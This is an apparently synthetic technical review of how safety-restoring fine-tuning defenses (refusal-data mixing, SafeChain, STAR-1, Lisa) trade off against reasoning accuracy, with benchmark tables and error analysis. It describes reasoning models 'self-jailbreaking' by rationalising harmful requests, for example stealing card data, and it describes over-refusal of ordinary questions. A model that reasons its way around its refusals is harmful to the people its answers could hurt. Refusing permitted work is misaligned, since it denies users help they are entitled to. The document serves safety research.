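# What chat-model fine-tuning defenses cost reasoning models in accuracy

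## Fine-tuning defenses, reasoning models and how the loss is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to fit a general model to a task, but a known side effect is that the model may stop refusing requests for help with a crime. This can happen when someone slips harmful examples into the training data, or even when every example is harmless. The term harmful fine-tuning covers both cases. A fine-tuning defense is a change to the data, the training objective or the weight updates that is meant to preserve the refusals.

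Researchers designed and tested most of these defenses on chat models, which are instruction-tuned models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), before answering. People build reasoning models for mathematics, science and code, so a defense that damages those abilities removes the reason to use the model. A defense that does little harm to chat models may still damage these abilities. This has to be tested, and the result depends on how the model learned to reason, when the defense acts and how the loss is measured.

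### From chat model to reasoning model

Current reasoning models differ from chat models in their training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious structural difference between the two, apart from a few designs that reason in hidden activations instead of text. To make a reasoning model, developers take a well-trained chat model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or one of the Qwen2.5 series, and train it further in one of two ways.

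In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects problems $x$ with written solutions $y$, each containing a long chain of thought and a final answer, and adjusts the weights to make those solutions more probable by maximizing the sum of $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over their tokens. The data set can be small. The s1.1 models, which appear repeatedly in experiments on safety training, were trained on about 1,000 examples. When a stronger reasoning model writes the solutions, SFT is a form of distillation. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are the best-known models trained this way.

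Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no written solutions. The model produces its own, a simple program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the reward $f$ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x,Y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the second term penalizes the trained model $\pi$ for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO, the most common algorithm for this, samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Many developers run SFT first and reinforcement learning second, an order that *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the dominant recipe since DeepSeek-R1.

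Neither objective has a term for refusals. The drift penalty in RLVR keeps the model near its starting point, but it applies only to the training prompts, which are mathematics or code problems.

### Why refusals weaken on the way

The loss of safety can be large. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and three reasoning models that other groups had made from it on 1,000 harmful prompts. The harmful score, the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer, was 16.7 for the chat model, 29.5 for LIMO32B, 50.7 for the DeepSeek distilled model and 60.4 for s1.1-32B. The reasoning models that were more accurate on science questions also had higher harmful scores, though three models are too few to establish a rule. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss of safety in DeepSeek, Qwen and LLaMA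 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety score of distilled models dropped from 80% to 20% on a set of adversarial prompts.

None of this training data contained harmful requests, so something in the harmless mathematics must weaken the models' refusals. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They prepared 20,480 mathematics problems with correct solutions in two versions, one with the full chain of thought and one with only the final solution. Training on the full version substantially raised the success rate of harmful requests in all three models they tried, while training on the final solutions alone raised it much less. After training on the full version, 67.3% of responses to harmful prompts contained what they call self-rationalization,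 such as a remark that the information is "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone and 6.3% before any training. They hypothesize that long chains of thought teach a model to look for a way around every obstacle, including its own refusal of a harmful request. However, they started from pretrained models that had not been instruction-tuned, so the refusals that weakened were not those of a finished chat model.

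Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe the same behavior in reasoning models made from safety-trained models. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, such a model writes in its chain of thought that the user may be a security professional testing defenses, and then it helps. The models can still recognize harmful requests, and when asked directly whether the prompts were safe, they labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. To test whether the excuses cause the compliance, the researchers stopped the model at such a sentence and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse disappeared. The original sentences moved the model's internal activations towards compliance (by 3.1 on their scale) and away from the direction associated with harm (by 2.9), while the rewritten ones barely moved them. Self-jailbreaking accounts for 20–60% of the successful harmful requests,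 depending on the model, so there are other causes too. Work on chat models usually treats lost refusals as forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites the weights that refusals depend on, but a reasoning model can keep those weights largely intact and still comply because it has reasoned that the request is acceptable.

### The dispute over verifiable rewards

Nearly all of that evidence concerns SFT. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR weakens refusals at all, and *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does not. The study compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with their starting models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. The average rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.75 points after SFT.

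They also offer a proof, which assumes that a model first picks a path of reasoning $r$ and then writes the tokens. Let $g(r)$ be the chance that the path solves the task. The optimum of the RLVR objective multiplies the starting probability of each path by $\exp(g(r)/\beta)$ and rescales, so successful paths become more common. If a path's success is statistically independent of its safety, this reweighting leaves average safety unchanged. The persistence that Ren and colleagues describe would violate independence, because the same habit helps with hard problems and undermines refusals. The proof also treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real network an update on a mathematics prompt changes the answers to other prompts.

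The average hides a difference between models trained from chat models and those that were not. On the largest collection, 1,000 prompts from a data set called BeaverTails, the big improvements were in two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lacks instruction tuning and gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts before RLVR. Their rates fell to 52.6% and 38.0%. The three models that started from chat models all got slightly worse, going from 14.3% to 14.9%, from 14.3% to 17.1%, and, for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9% to 15.7%. That last rise is about four standard errors if the two measurements are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although on the four smaller collections the same model stayed within 2.5 points of its starting rate. For comparison, s1.1-32B, made by SFT from the same chat model, reached 50.3% on BeaverTails. In these data,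 RLVR appears to weaken refusals far less than SFT does, but it would be too strong to say that it had no effect on the models that started from chat models.

Yong and Bach report much worse results. Their starting models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of prompts, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. The reasoning versions include two families, UniReason and Nemotron, that they describe as trained with reinforcement learning only. These families are weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning than that description suggests, because a model whose reinforcement learning began from an already distilled checkpoint could have lost its refusals earlier. Yong and Bach also counted an answer as harmful if their judge rated it 2 or higher on a five-point scale, which is a low threshold.

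In tests by Kini and colleagues, GRPO models produced more toxic text than matched chat models (31.4% against 17.7%), and SFT models produced the most (41.9%). These tests measured toxic continuations, so they provide little evidence about how the models respond to requests for help with a crime. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals collapse after RLVR, but these were cases of a model declining to answer because it was uncertain, so they also provide little evidence about such requests.

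On balance, SFT on long chains of thought weakens refusals, often severely. RLVR from a chat model seems to weaken them mildly, at least in runs like those of Cho and colleagues, which produced modest reasoning gains. Longer runs could have different effects.

### Three families of defense

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Three families matter most for reasoning accuracy.

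Refusal-data mixing adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data, so the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the new task. The main choices are how many of these examples to add and whether each refusal includes a chain of thought.

In immunization, the developer gives the model extra safety training before anyone fine-tunes it, with an objective designed to make its refusals hard to undo. Vaccine and Booster are two such methods. The advantage is that the developer does not need to control the later fine-tuning, which a customer may run.

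Safe-subspace projection modifies the weight updates. It estimates which directions in weight space leave refusals unchanged and removes the component of each update that lies outside them, either during training or, as in Safe LoRA, afterwards. The loss in accuracy depends on how much of what the model needs for reasoning lies in the removed component.

The number of weights that training can change also matters. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W$, of size $d \times k$, and trains a matrix $BA$ that is added to it, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$ and the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. Developers adopted LoRA to save memory, but it also limits how much training can change the model, which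 is why it is among the possible ways to protect reasoning.

### Protecting refusals and restoring them

Papers often conflate two training situations. In the first, the model still has its refusals, and the developer wants to keep them through a round of fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a chat model into a reasoning model. The three families of defense were designed for this situation. In the second, the reasoning model is finished and its refusals have already weakened, so the developer adds a stage of safety training, called realignment, to restore them.

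Most published accuracy losses come from realignment, which is safety training applied to a finished reasoning model. Huang and colleagues downloaded finished reasoning models and trained all their weights for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 safety examples. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety SFT on reasoning models frequently lowers their scores on science questions and competition mathematics. Yong and Bach instead retrained the original chat model on the s1.1 reasoning data with safety examples mixed in, and they note that this differs from safety training applied afterwards.

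An accuracy loss found in one situation may not carry over to the other. In realignment on safety data alone, every update pushes the model towards refusals, and nothing in the data trains it to derive answers correctly. With mixing, training includes reasoning examples until the last step. Developers may use LoRA or add reasoning data in either situation, so the name of a method does not identify which one an experiment tested.

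The safety tax is the drop in reasoning accuracy that safety training causes:

$$\text{safety tax} = A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}},$$

where both terms are accuracies of the same reasoning model, in percent, before and after the safety training. A positive number is a loss. When s1.1-32B goes from 58.6% to 35.4% on a science benchmark after training on short refusals, as in one of Huang and colleagues' runs, the tax is 23.2 percentage points. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any loss of general capability including helpfulness, so figures under this name are not always comparable.

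The formula requires a reasoning model that exists before the safety training. Immunization comes before the reasoning training, so there is no such model. The fair comparison is then between two models given identical reasoning training, one with the defense and one without. Both should be trained for the same amount of time, and long enough that a defense that only slows learning isn't mistaken for one that destroys ability. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy outside mathematics often dips early in SFT on long chains of thought and recovers later. They also found that, with the number of updates fixed at 640, changing only the training schedule moved one model's score on competition mathematics between 48.0% and 66.0%.

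Reasoning training can also reduce safety, which is the reverse of the safety tax. For example, the harmful score rose by 43.7 points between the Qwen chat model and s1.1-32B. Both losses are called a trade-off between safety and reasoning. Defenses are used to address the loss of safety, and the safety tax is one of their drawbacks.

### The benchmarks and their sampling error

Most of the accuracy figures come from six benchmarks. The last column of the table gives each benchmark's standard error at a score of 50%, where the standard error is largest.

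| Benchmark | Problems | Content | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | Competition mathematics; whole-number answers | 9.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Graduate-level science; four options | 3.6 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | Competition mathematics of mixed difficulty | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade-school word problems | 1.4 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | Short Python functions; unit tests decide | 3.9 points |
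| MBPP | 500 in the test split | Basic Python tasks; unit tests decide | 2.2 points |

Guessing scores almost nothing on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but about 25% on GPQA. A model that scores 35% on GPQA is therefore only about 10 points above chance. The experiments on fine-tuning defenses use small open-weight models that score well below the maximum. For example, s1.1-32B starts at 58.6%.

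If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 40% on AIME's 30 problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 30} = 0.089$, or about 9 points. For a score of 58.6% on GPQA's 198 questions, it is $\sqrt{0.586 \times 0.414 / 198} = 0.035$, or about 3.5 points. A safety tax is the difference between two such scores, so it is noisier than either. If we treat the scores as independent, a fall from 40% to 30% on AIME has a standard error of about 12 points. That fall is a difference of three problems and could easily be luck. The true error is usually somewhat smaller because both models are tested on the same problems, but papers seldom publish the problem-by-problem results needed to calculate it.

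Reasoning models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and miss it in another. Ren and colleagues average ten runs on AIME, which removes most of that variation. Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems, because another 30 might have been easier or harder.

Harmful scores are more precise. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 60.4% has a standard error of 1.5 points. Many experiments can therefore show convincingly that a defense restored refusals, but only roughly how much it reduced accuracy, especially if accuracy was measured on AIME.

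### Wrong answers that are not failures of reasoning

A model can get a benchmark question wrong for reasons that have little to do with reasoning, such as the token limit. Evaluators cap the length of a response to save computing time. Yong and Bach allowed 8,000 tokens of thinking in their accuracy tests, while Ren and colleagues allowed 32,768 for the whole response. If a model needs 10,000 tokens for a hard problem, the smaller cap cuts it off before it answers, and the problem counts as failed. Safety training that lengthens the chain of thought can therefore lower the score without making the reasoning worse. Training that shortens the chain can also hide a real decline in reasoning, because fewer responses reach the cap.

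Answer extraction is another source of error. A program has to find the final answer in pages of text, usually by looking for a box or a fixed phrase. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes a strict rule for assigning rewards in training, which requires the answer to appear in a box and match exactly, within a response of at most 8,192 tokens. If an evaluator applies such a rule, a model that has learned a new way of ending its responses from the safety data may solve the problem and still score zero.

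Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has the same effect on the score. Kini and colleagues give an extreme case from outside mathematics. Their SFT reasoning models refused 73.6% of a set of ordinary news questions and answered almost none of the set correctly.

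## Refusal data added after reasoning training

The simplest way to restore lost refusals is to train the finished reasoning model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Huang and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose from this training, and named the loss the "safety tax". They followed the order DeepSeek used to build R1, with reasoning training first and safety training second. Instead of doing the reasoning training themselves, they downloaded three finished 32-billion-parameter models: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek32B from here on) and LIMO32B.

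The second stage was five epochs of full supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 safety examples, with a learning rate (the size of each optimizer step) that started at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and then decayed. The faster of the two runs on s1.1-32B took ten minutes on eight H200 graphics processors. The examples included no mathematics, science or code, which makes the experiment harsher than the DeepSeek training it was modeled on. DeepSeek's second stage used reinforcement learning and, according to its report, aimed to improve harmlessness and refine reasoning at the same time.

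### The two safety datasets

Huang and colleagues built the first dataset, DirectRefusal, from BeaverTails-refusal, a collection of harmful questions and refusals. They inserted the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", before every refusal. The refusals are a few sentences long and vary with the question.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the second dataset, described in *SafeChain*, from 50,000 requests in WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, some worded plainly and some disguised as jailbreaks. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model answered each request five times. They kept a request only if Llama-Guard, an automatic safety classifier, judged all five responses safe, then picked one at random. This left 40,000 examples with long chains of thought, in which the model typically considers why someone might ask, what the law says and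 what harm could follow before it declines.

More than half of SafeChain's examples (22,112 of 40,000) are harmless requests. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples, all from the plainly worded harmful requests, so their version contains no requests that the model should help with.

### Results on s1.1-32B

Both datasets made s1.1-32B safer and less accurate. The table includes the Qwen chat model that s1.1-32B was fine-tuned from. Accuracies are in percent, and the average weights the three benchmarks equally.

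| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

With DirectRefusal, the safety tax is 30.91 points of average accuracy. Reasoning training had raised the average by only 22.64 points, so ten minutes of refusal training left the model 8.27 points below the original chat model. Its only advantage over the chat model is its very low harmful score.

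The losses are too large to be sampling error. If the scores are treated as independent, the drop is nearly 17 standard errors on MATH500, nearly five on GPQA, and more than two on AIME, where the model went from solving twelve problems to four. The shortfall against the chat model could be chance on AIME (one problem) and GPQA (ten questions), but on MATH500 it is 16.4 points, or about five standard errors.

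The 7.09-point drop in average accuracy after SafeChain training is much less certain. Nearly half of it comes from AIME, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve, because AIME's 30 problems count for a third of the average. The model also answered 14 fewer GPQA questions correctly, a loss of about 1.4 standard errors, and solved 21 fewer MATH500 problems, a loss of about 2.2 standard errors. However, all three scores fell, and across the 728 problems the model solved 548 instead of 586, a difference of 38 with a standard error of about 14. SafeChain training probably reduced accuracy in this run, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

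SafeChain also restored less safety, leaving the harmful score almost twice as high as the chat model's. This safety comparison somewhat favors DirectRefusal, because its training questions and the 1,000 test prompts both come from the BeaverTails family, while SafeChain's requests come from a different collection.

It is unclear why DirectRefusal lowers accuracy so much, because Huang and colleagues did not report how often the trained models refused benchmark questions or how long their chains of thought became. Every training example has the same one-sentence thought and none has a harmless request, so the model can reduce its loss by making that sentence more likely after any prompt. If the model learns this shortcut, it might refuse a geometry problem, or think for one line and guess. Shorter thinking alone probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the chat model solves 65.2%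 of MATH500 without a long chain of thought.

In one example from Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B was asked for the Spanish equivalent of the F-word. It reasoned for more than 700 words and found the word. After SafeChain training, the model reasoned for less time and answered, wrongly, that no such word begins with F. After DirectRefusal training, it refused at once. Huang and colleagues suggest that weakened reasoning may explain the wrong answer, though one example is weak evidence for that. The example also gives an idea of how broad the harmful score is, since both answers are labeled "hate speech" and "offensive language" even though the question is about vocabulary.

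### Results on the other two models

For DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on GPQA only.

| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek32B | LIMO32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA before safety training | 58.59 | 55.56 | 49.49 |
| GPQA after DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 40.40 | 34.85 |
| GPQA after SafeChain | 51.52 | 54.55 | 41.41 |
| Harmful score before | 60.4 | 50.7 | 29.5 |
| Harmful score after DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
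| Harmful score after SafeChain | 30.8 | 42.1 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of the two additional models by about 15 points each, roughly three standard errors. All three models ended at or below the chat model's 40.40%. s1.1-32B lost more than two thirds of its margin over chance.

DeepSeek32B's score fell to exactly the chat model's, but the drop may not equal what it had gained from reasoning training, because the chat model may not be its source. Huang and colleagues treat all three models as descendants of the same Qwen chat model, but Jiang and colleagues list DeepSeek32B's source as Qwen2.5-32B, the version without instruction tuning. If Jiang and colleagues are right, the chat model is the wrong baseline for measuring both DeepSeek32B's gain in accuracy and its loss of safety.

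The SafeChain results fit poorly with a trade-off between accuracy and safety. LIMO32B lost 8.08 points on GPQA after training, and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5. That rise is within sampling error, and the accuracy loss is only about 1.6 standard errors, so we can say at most that training probably lowered accuracy without measurably improving safety. DeepSeek32B lost only 1.01 points on GPQA, or two questions, while its harmful score fell by 8.6 points, nearly four standard errors.

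Huang and colleagues conjecture that SafeChain reduced DeepSeek32B's accuracy only slightly because another DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's training responses. They add that the safety gain was also small, and conclude that the trade-off between safety and accuracy still holds. LIMO32B counts against that conclusion, because it had the largest GPQA loss from SafeChain and no safety gain. Results from three models, with a standard error of about five points on each loss, can't confirm or rule out the trade-off.

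### The dispute with the SafeChain paper

Jiang and colleagues reported that training on SafeChain preserves reasoning and sometimes improves it. Huang and colleagues say their own result contradicts this. Jiang and colleagues used two smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and trained them on all 40,000 examples. The table gives the results in percent. StrongReject is a set of harmful requests, and LiveCodeBench is another coding benchmark.

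| Benchmark | Qwen-7B before | Qwen-7B after | Llama-8B before | Llama-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 29.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 40.5 |
| Safe responses on StrongReject | 36.4 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 62.3 |

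"Preserved" describes the mathematics scores reasonably well. GSM8K and MATH500 scores changed by at most 3.4 points. On AIME, one model solved two fewer problems and the other solved eight more.

The claim of improvement is harder to accept because, apart from the Llama model's eight extra AIME problems, the largest gain is on HumanEval, where both starting scores look too low. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested the same two models before any safety training and got HumanEval scores of 73.8% and 76.8%, well above what Jiang and colleagues found even after SafeChain. They also got 33.3% for the Llama model on AIME, twice the starting score in the table. Fine-tuning probably raised the HumanEval scores by fixing a problem with the form of the output, such as repetition, which Jiang and colleagues mention as a problem in their coding tests.

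The SafeChain paper reports another run that trained the models on the same 40,000 requests with answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no long chain of thought. This also raised the Qwen model's HumanEval score, to 62.2%, but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 39.3% to 14.5%. The Llama model's MATH500 score fell from 86.6% to 70.0%. On StrongReject, at least 95% of each model's responses were safe. These accuracy losses are a large safety tax, and they follow the pattern Huang and colleagues found with DirectRefusal, in which short answers restored more safety than long chains of thought but reduced accuracy more.

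The two experiments on SafeChain differed in almost every setting.

| | Huang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three 32B models | DeepSeek distilled models, 7B and 8B |
| SafeChain examples | 1,000, all harmful requests | 40,000, of which 55% are harmless requests |
| Epochs | 5 | 2 |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Accuracy tests | AIME, GPQA, MATH500 | Three mathematics and three coding benchmarks |

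The amount of training data can't explain why Huang and colleagues saw larger losses than Jiang and colleagues, because Huang's models processed only 5,000 examples, counting repeats, while Jiang's processed 80,000. The higher learning rate, the absence of harmless requests or the choice of models could explain the difference, but neither paper varied these one at a time.

The two studies found nearly the same results for the one type of model they both tested. Jiang and colleagues tested only DeepSeek distilled models, and the one such model in the later study lost 1.01 points. The later study found larger losses in s1.1-32B and LIMO32B, which other groups trained on different reasoning data.

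*Beyond SFT* independently tests SafeChain on the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and on Qwen3-8B, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Every reasoning score fell. The DeepSeek model lost 0.8 points on GPQA, 1.0 on MATH500, 3.7 on AIME 2024 and 1.9 on AIME 2025. Qwen3-8B lost 2.5, 1.4, 6.6 and 1.5 points on the same benchmarks. These losses are small, but the researchers trained for only one epoch, after noticing that longer training on SafeChain substantially degraded reasoning. Safety didn't improve either. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1 with higher being safer, the DeepSeek model stayed at 0.37 and Qwen3-8B fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

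These results suggest that SafeChain lowers the accuracy of DeepSeek distilled models by a few points at most. Jiang and colleagues make the stronger claim that it can improve reasoning, but their evidence is coding scores that started suspiciously low and a handful of AIME problems. It is also unclear how much SafeChain improves safety, because the gain they measured disappeared in the retest.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

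Huang and colleagues conclude from their two tables that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. They limit this conclusion to the sequence of training stages they studied and say their observations may not carry over to safety training by reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since dropped these qualifications. The survey by Wang and colleagues, which cites the experiment, defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance.

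The experiment is too narrow to generalize from. All three models are Qwen models of the same size, and every run used supervised fine-tuning on safety data alone, with the same learning rate and number of epochs.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) replicated the accuracy loss in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, training the smaller s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, and GPQA fell to 25.8%, about what guessing would give. The two papers share an author, so the replication isn't fully independent. The absolute scores also call for some caution, because the same evaluation gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model only 19.2% on MATH500, where Wang, Tu and colleagues measured 65.2%. Part of that gap may come from the 5,000-token cap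 or from how the evaluation recognized answers, and the same problems could inflate the measured accuracy loss.

The learning rate is the most obvious thing to change, and results on another dataset, STAR-1, suggest that it matters. STAR-1 consists of 1,000 harmful requests with responses by DeepSeek-R1, in which the model reasons about a written safety policy before it refuses. Its creators started with about 41,000 candidates, kept only those that GPT-4o gave full marks for safety, relevance and sound reasoning, and then chose a varied subset. Three groups trained models on the same 1,000 examples for five epochs. Each average below covers a different set of benchmarks, so only the changes are comparable.

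| Study | Model | Learning rate | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond SFT* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| *Beyond SFT* | Qwen3-8B | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 57.8 | 40.7 |

At the learning rate that Huang and colleagues used, accuracy fell by 17.1 points. At the two lower rates, it fell by between zero and three points. Wang, Tu and colleagues trained five distilled DeepSeek models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and report an average accuracy loss of 1.1% and an average safety improvement of 40%. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 45.4% safe responses to 93.3%, so the small accuracy loss was not simply due to ineffective training.

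These runs differ in more than learning rate. The last row also switches from a DeepSeek distilled model to s1.1-7B, and STAR-1's responses come from DeepSeek-R1 itself. Batch sizes differ too. Wang, Tu and colleagues used 128 examples per update, so their whole run had only about 40 updates. Still, the results show that five epochs of full fine-tuning on 1,000 safety examples can restore refusals with little loss of accuracy. None of these groups trained on DirectRefusal at a lower learning rate, so we don't yet know how much of the 30.91-point drop is due to its fixed thought and how much to the higher rate.

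Changing the training method also reduces the accuracy loss. *Beyond SFT* trained the same two models by reinforcement learning on STAR-1's requests, with a separate reward model scoring each response. The DeepSeek model's AttaQ score rose from 0.37 to 0.78, and none of its four reasoning scores fell. Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points on GPQA, well within sampling error, and its other three scores stayed the same or rose. Each model's reasoning may have changed so little because it learned from its own responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning would have trained it to imitate another model's.

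Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-free method in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. In each round they made 30 slightly perturbed copies of a model, scored the copies' responses for safety and helpfulness, and moved the weights towards the better copies, with a penalty to keep the weights near their starting values. With 30 training prompts, the method made the 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker model safer and largely kept its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems. This is a single case, and the same language model judged the responses in training and in the final test, which may exaggerate the safety gain.

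There is also a theoretical argument against "unavoidable". Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, consider one training step that uses safety data and reasoning data together. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Compared with a step on the reasoning data alone, the safety data reduce reasoning performance by approximately

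$$-\eta \, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle .$$

This is a loss only if the inner product is negative, meaning that the two gradients partly oppose each other. The developer can then subtract from $g_s$ the component that opposes $g_r$, which brings the approximate loss to zero. The argument ignores terms of order $\eta^2$, so it is weakest for large steps, and the subtraction protects only the kind of reasoning that the reasoning data represent. The developer also needs reasoning data to compute $g_r$, and cannot otherwise tell which part of a safety update will harm reasoning. Huang and colleagues used no such data in their training.

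The experiment by Huang and colleagues therefore shows only that short refusals with a fixed thought, at a high learning rate and with no reasoning data, destroy most of what reasoning training added to a Qwen model. This is a narrower conclusion than their wording suggests. It provides no evidence that reasoning models are more fragile than chat models under this treatment, because they never trained the Qwen chat model on the same 1,000 refusals. Wang, Tu and colleagues did train chat models on STAR-1, and report that these were more prone to forgetting than the reasoning models. However, STAR-1's long chains of thought are unlike a chat model's usual output, just as DirectRefusal's one-line thoughts are unlike a reasoning model's.

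## Mixing refusal data with reasoning data

Huang and colleagues used no reasoning data in their safety training, so the obvious remedy is to add some. Refusal-data mixing for chat models already combines the two kinds of data, but it adds refusals to task examples instead of the reverse.

### How it works for chat models

The simplest version is SafeInstr, from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024). It mixes refusals into the training data, usually at a few percent of the total, and leaves the rest of training unchanged.

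Lisa, which Huang, Hu and colleagues published in 2024 before they measured the safety tax, keeps the two kinds of data apart. Training alternates between a phase on safety data and a phase on the user's data. Each phase minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data for that phase and $\tilde\theta$ is the model's weights at the end of the previous phase. The second part is called a proximal term. It penalizes the model for moving far from $\tilde\theta$, so a phase on the user's data can't undo all of the safety phase before it. A larger $\rho$ holds the weights more tightly.

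In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on chat models. They trained each model with rank-32 LoRA for ten epochs on grade-school mathematics, mixed with harmful examples equal to 10% of the mathematics examples. SafeInstr added 3% refusals. They counted an answer as harmful if a judge rated it above 2 on a five-point scale. All figures are averages over four sources of harmful examples.

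| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful score | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.71 | 19.02 | 62.32 | 30.60 |
| No defense | 86.77 | 87.93 | 72.27 | 91.36 |
| SafeInstr | 86.28 | 73.59 | 72.21 | 82.01 |
| Lisa | 78.45 | 19.12 | 65.03 | 24.19 |
| SPARD | 85.77 | 9.45 | 71.23 | 12.09 |

SafeInstr lowered accuracy by 0.49 and 0.06 points compared with undefended training, well within sampling error. It also gave little protection, probably because the harmful examples outnumbered the refusals by about three to one. Choosing refusals that resembled the mathematics data didn't help; the Qwen model's harmful score was then 74.62. A few percent of refusals may be enough when the rest of the data is harmless, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that case.

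Lisa kept the models as safe as they were before fine-tuning, but their accuracy was 8.32 and 7.24 points lower than with undefended training. The Qwen model gained less than one point from ten epochs of mathematics, compared with nine points without a defense, so it failed to learn something new rather than losing an ability it already had. The likely reason is Lisa's proximal term, which keeps the model close to where it started. The gap was smaller in other runs: 2.95 points on Qwen3-8B, 2.09 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and 4.6 on the coding benchmark MBPP.

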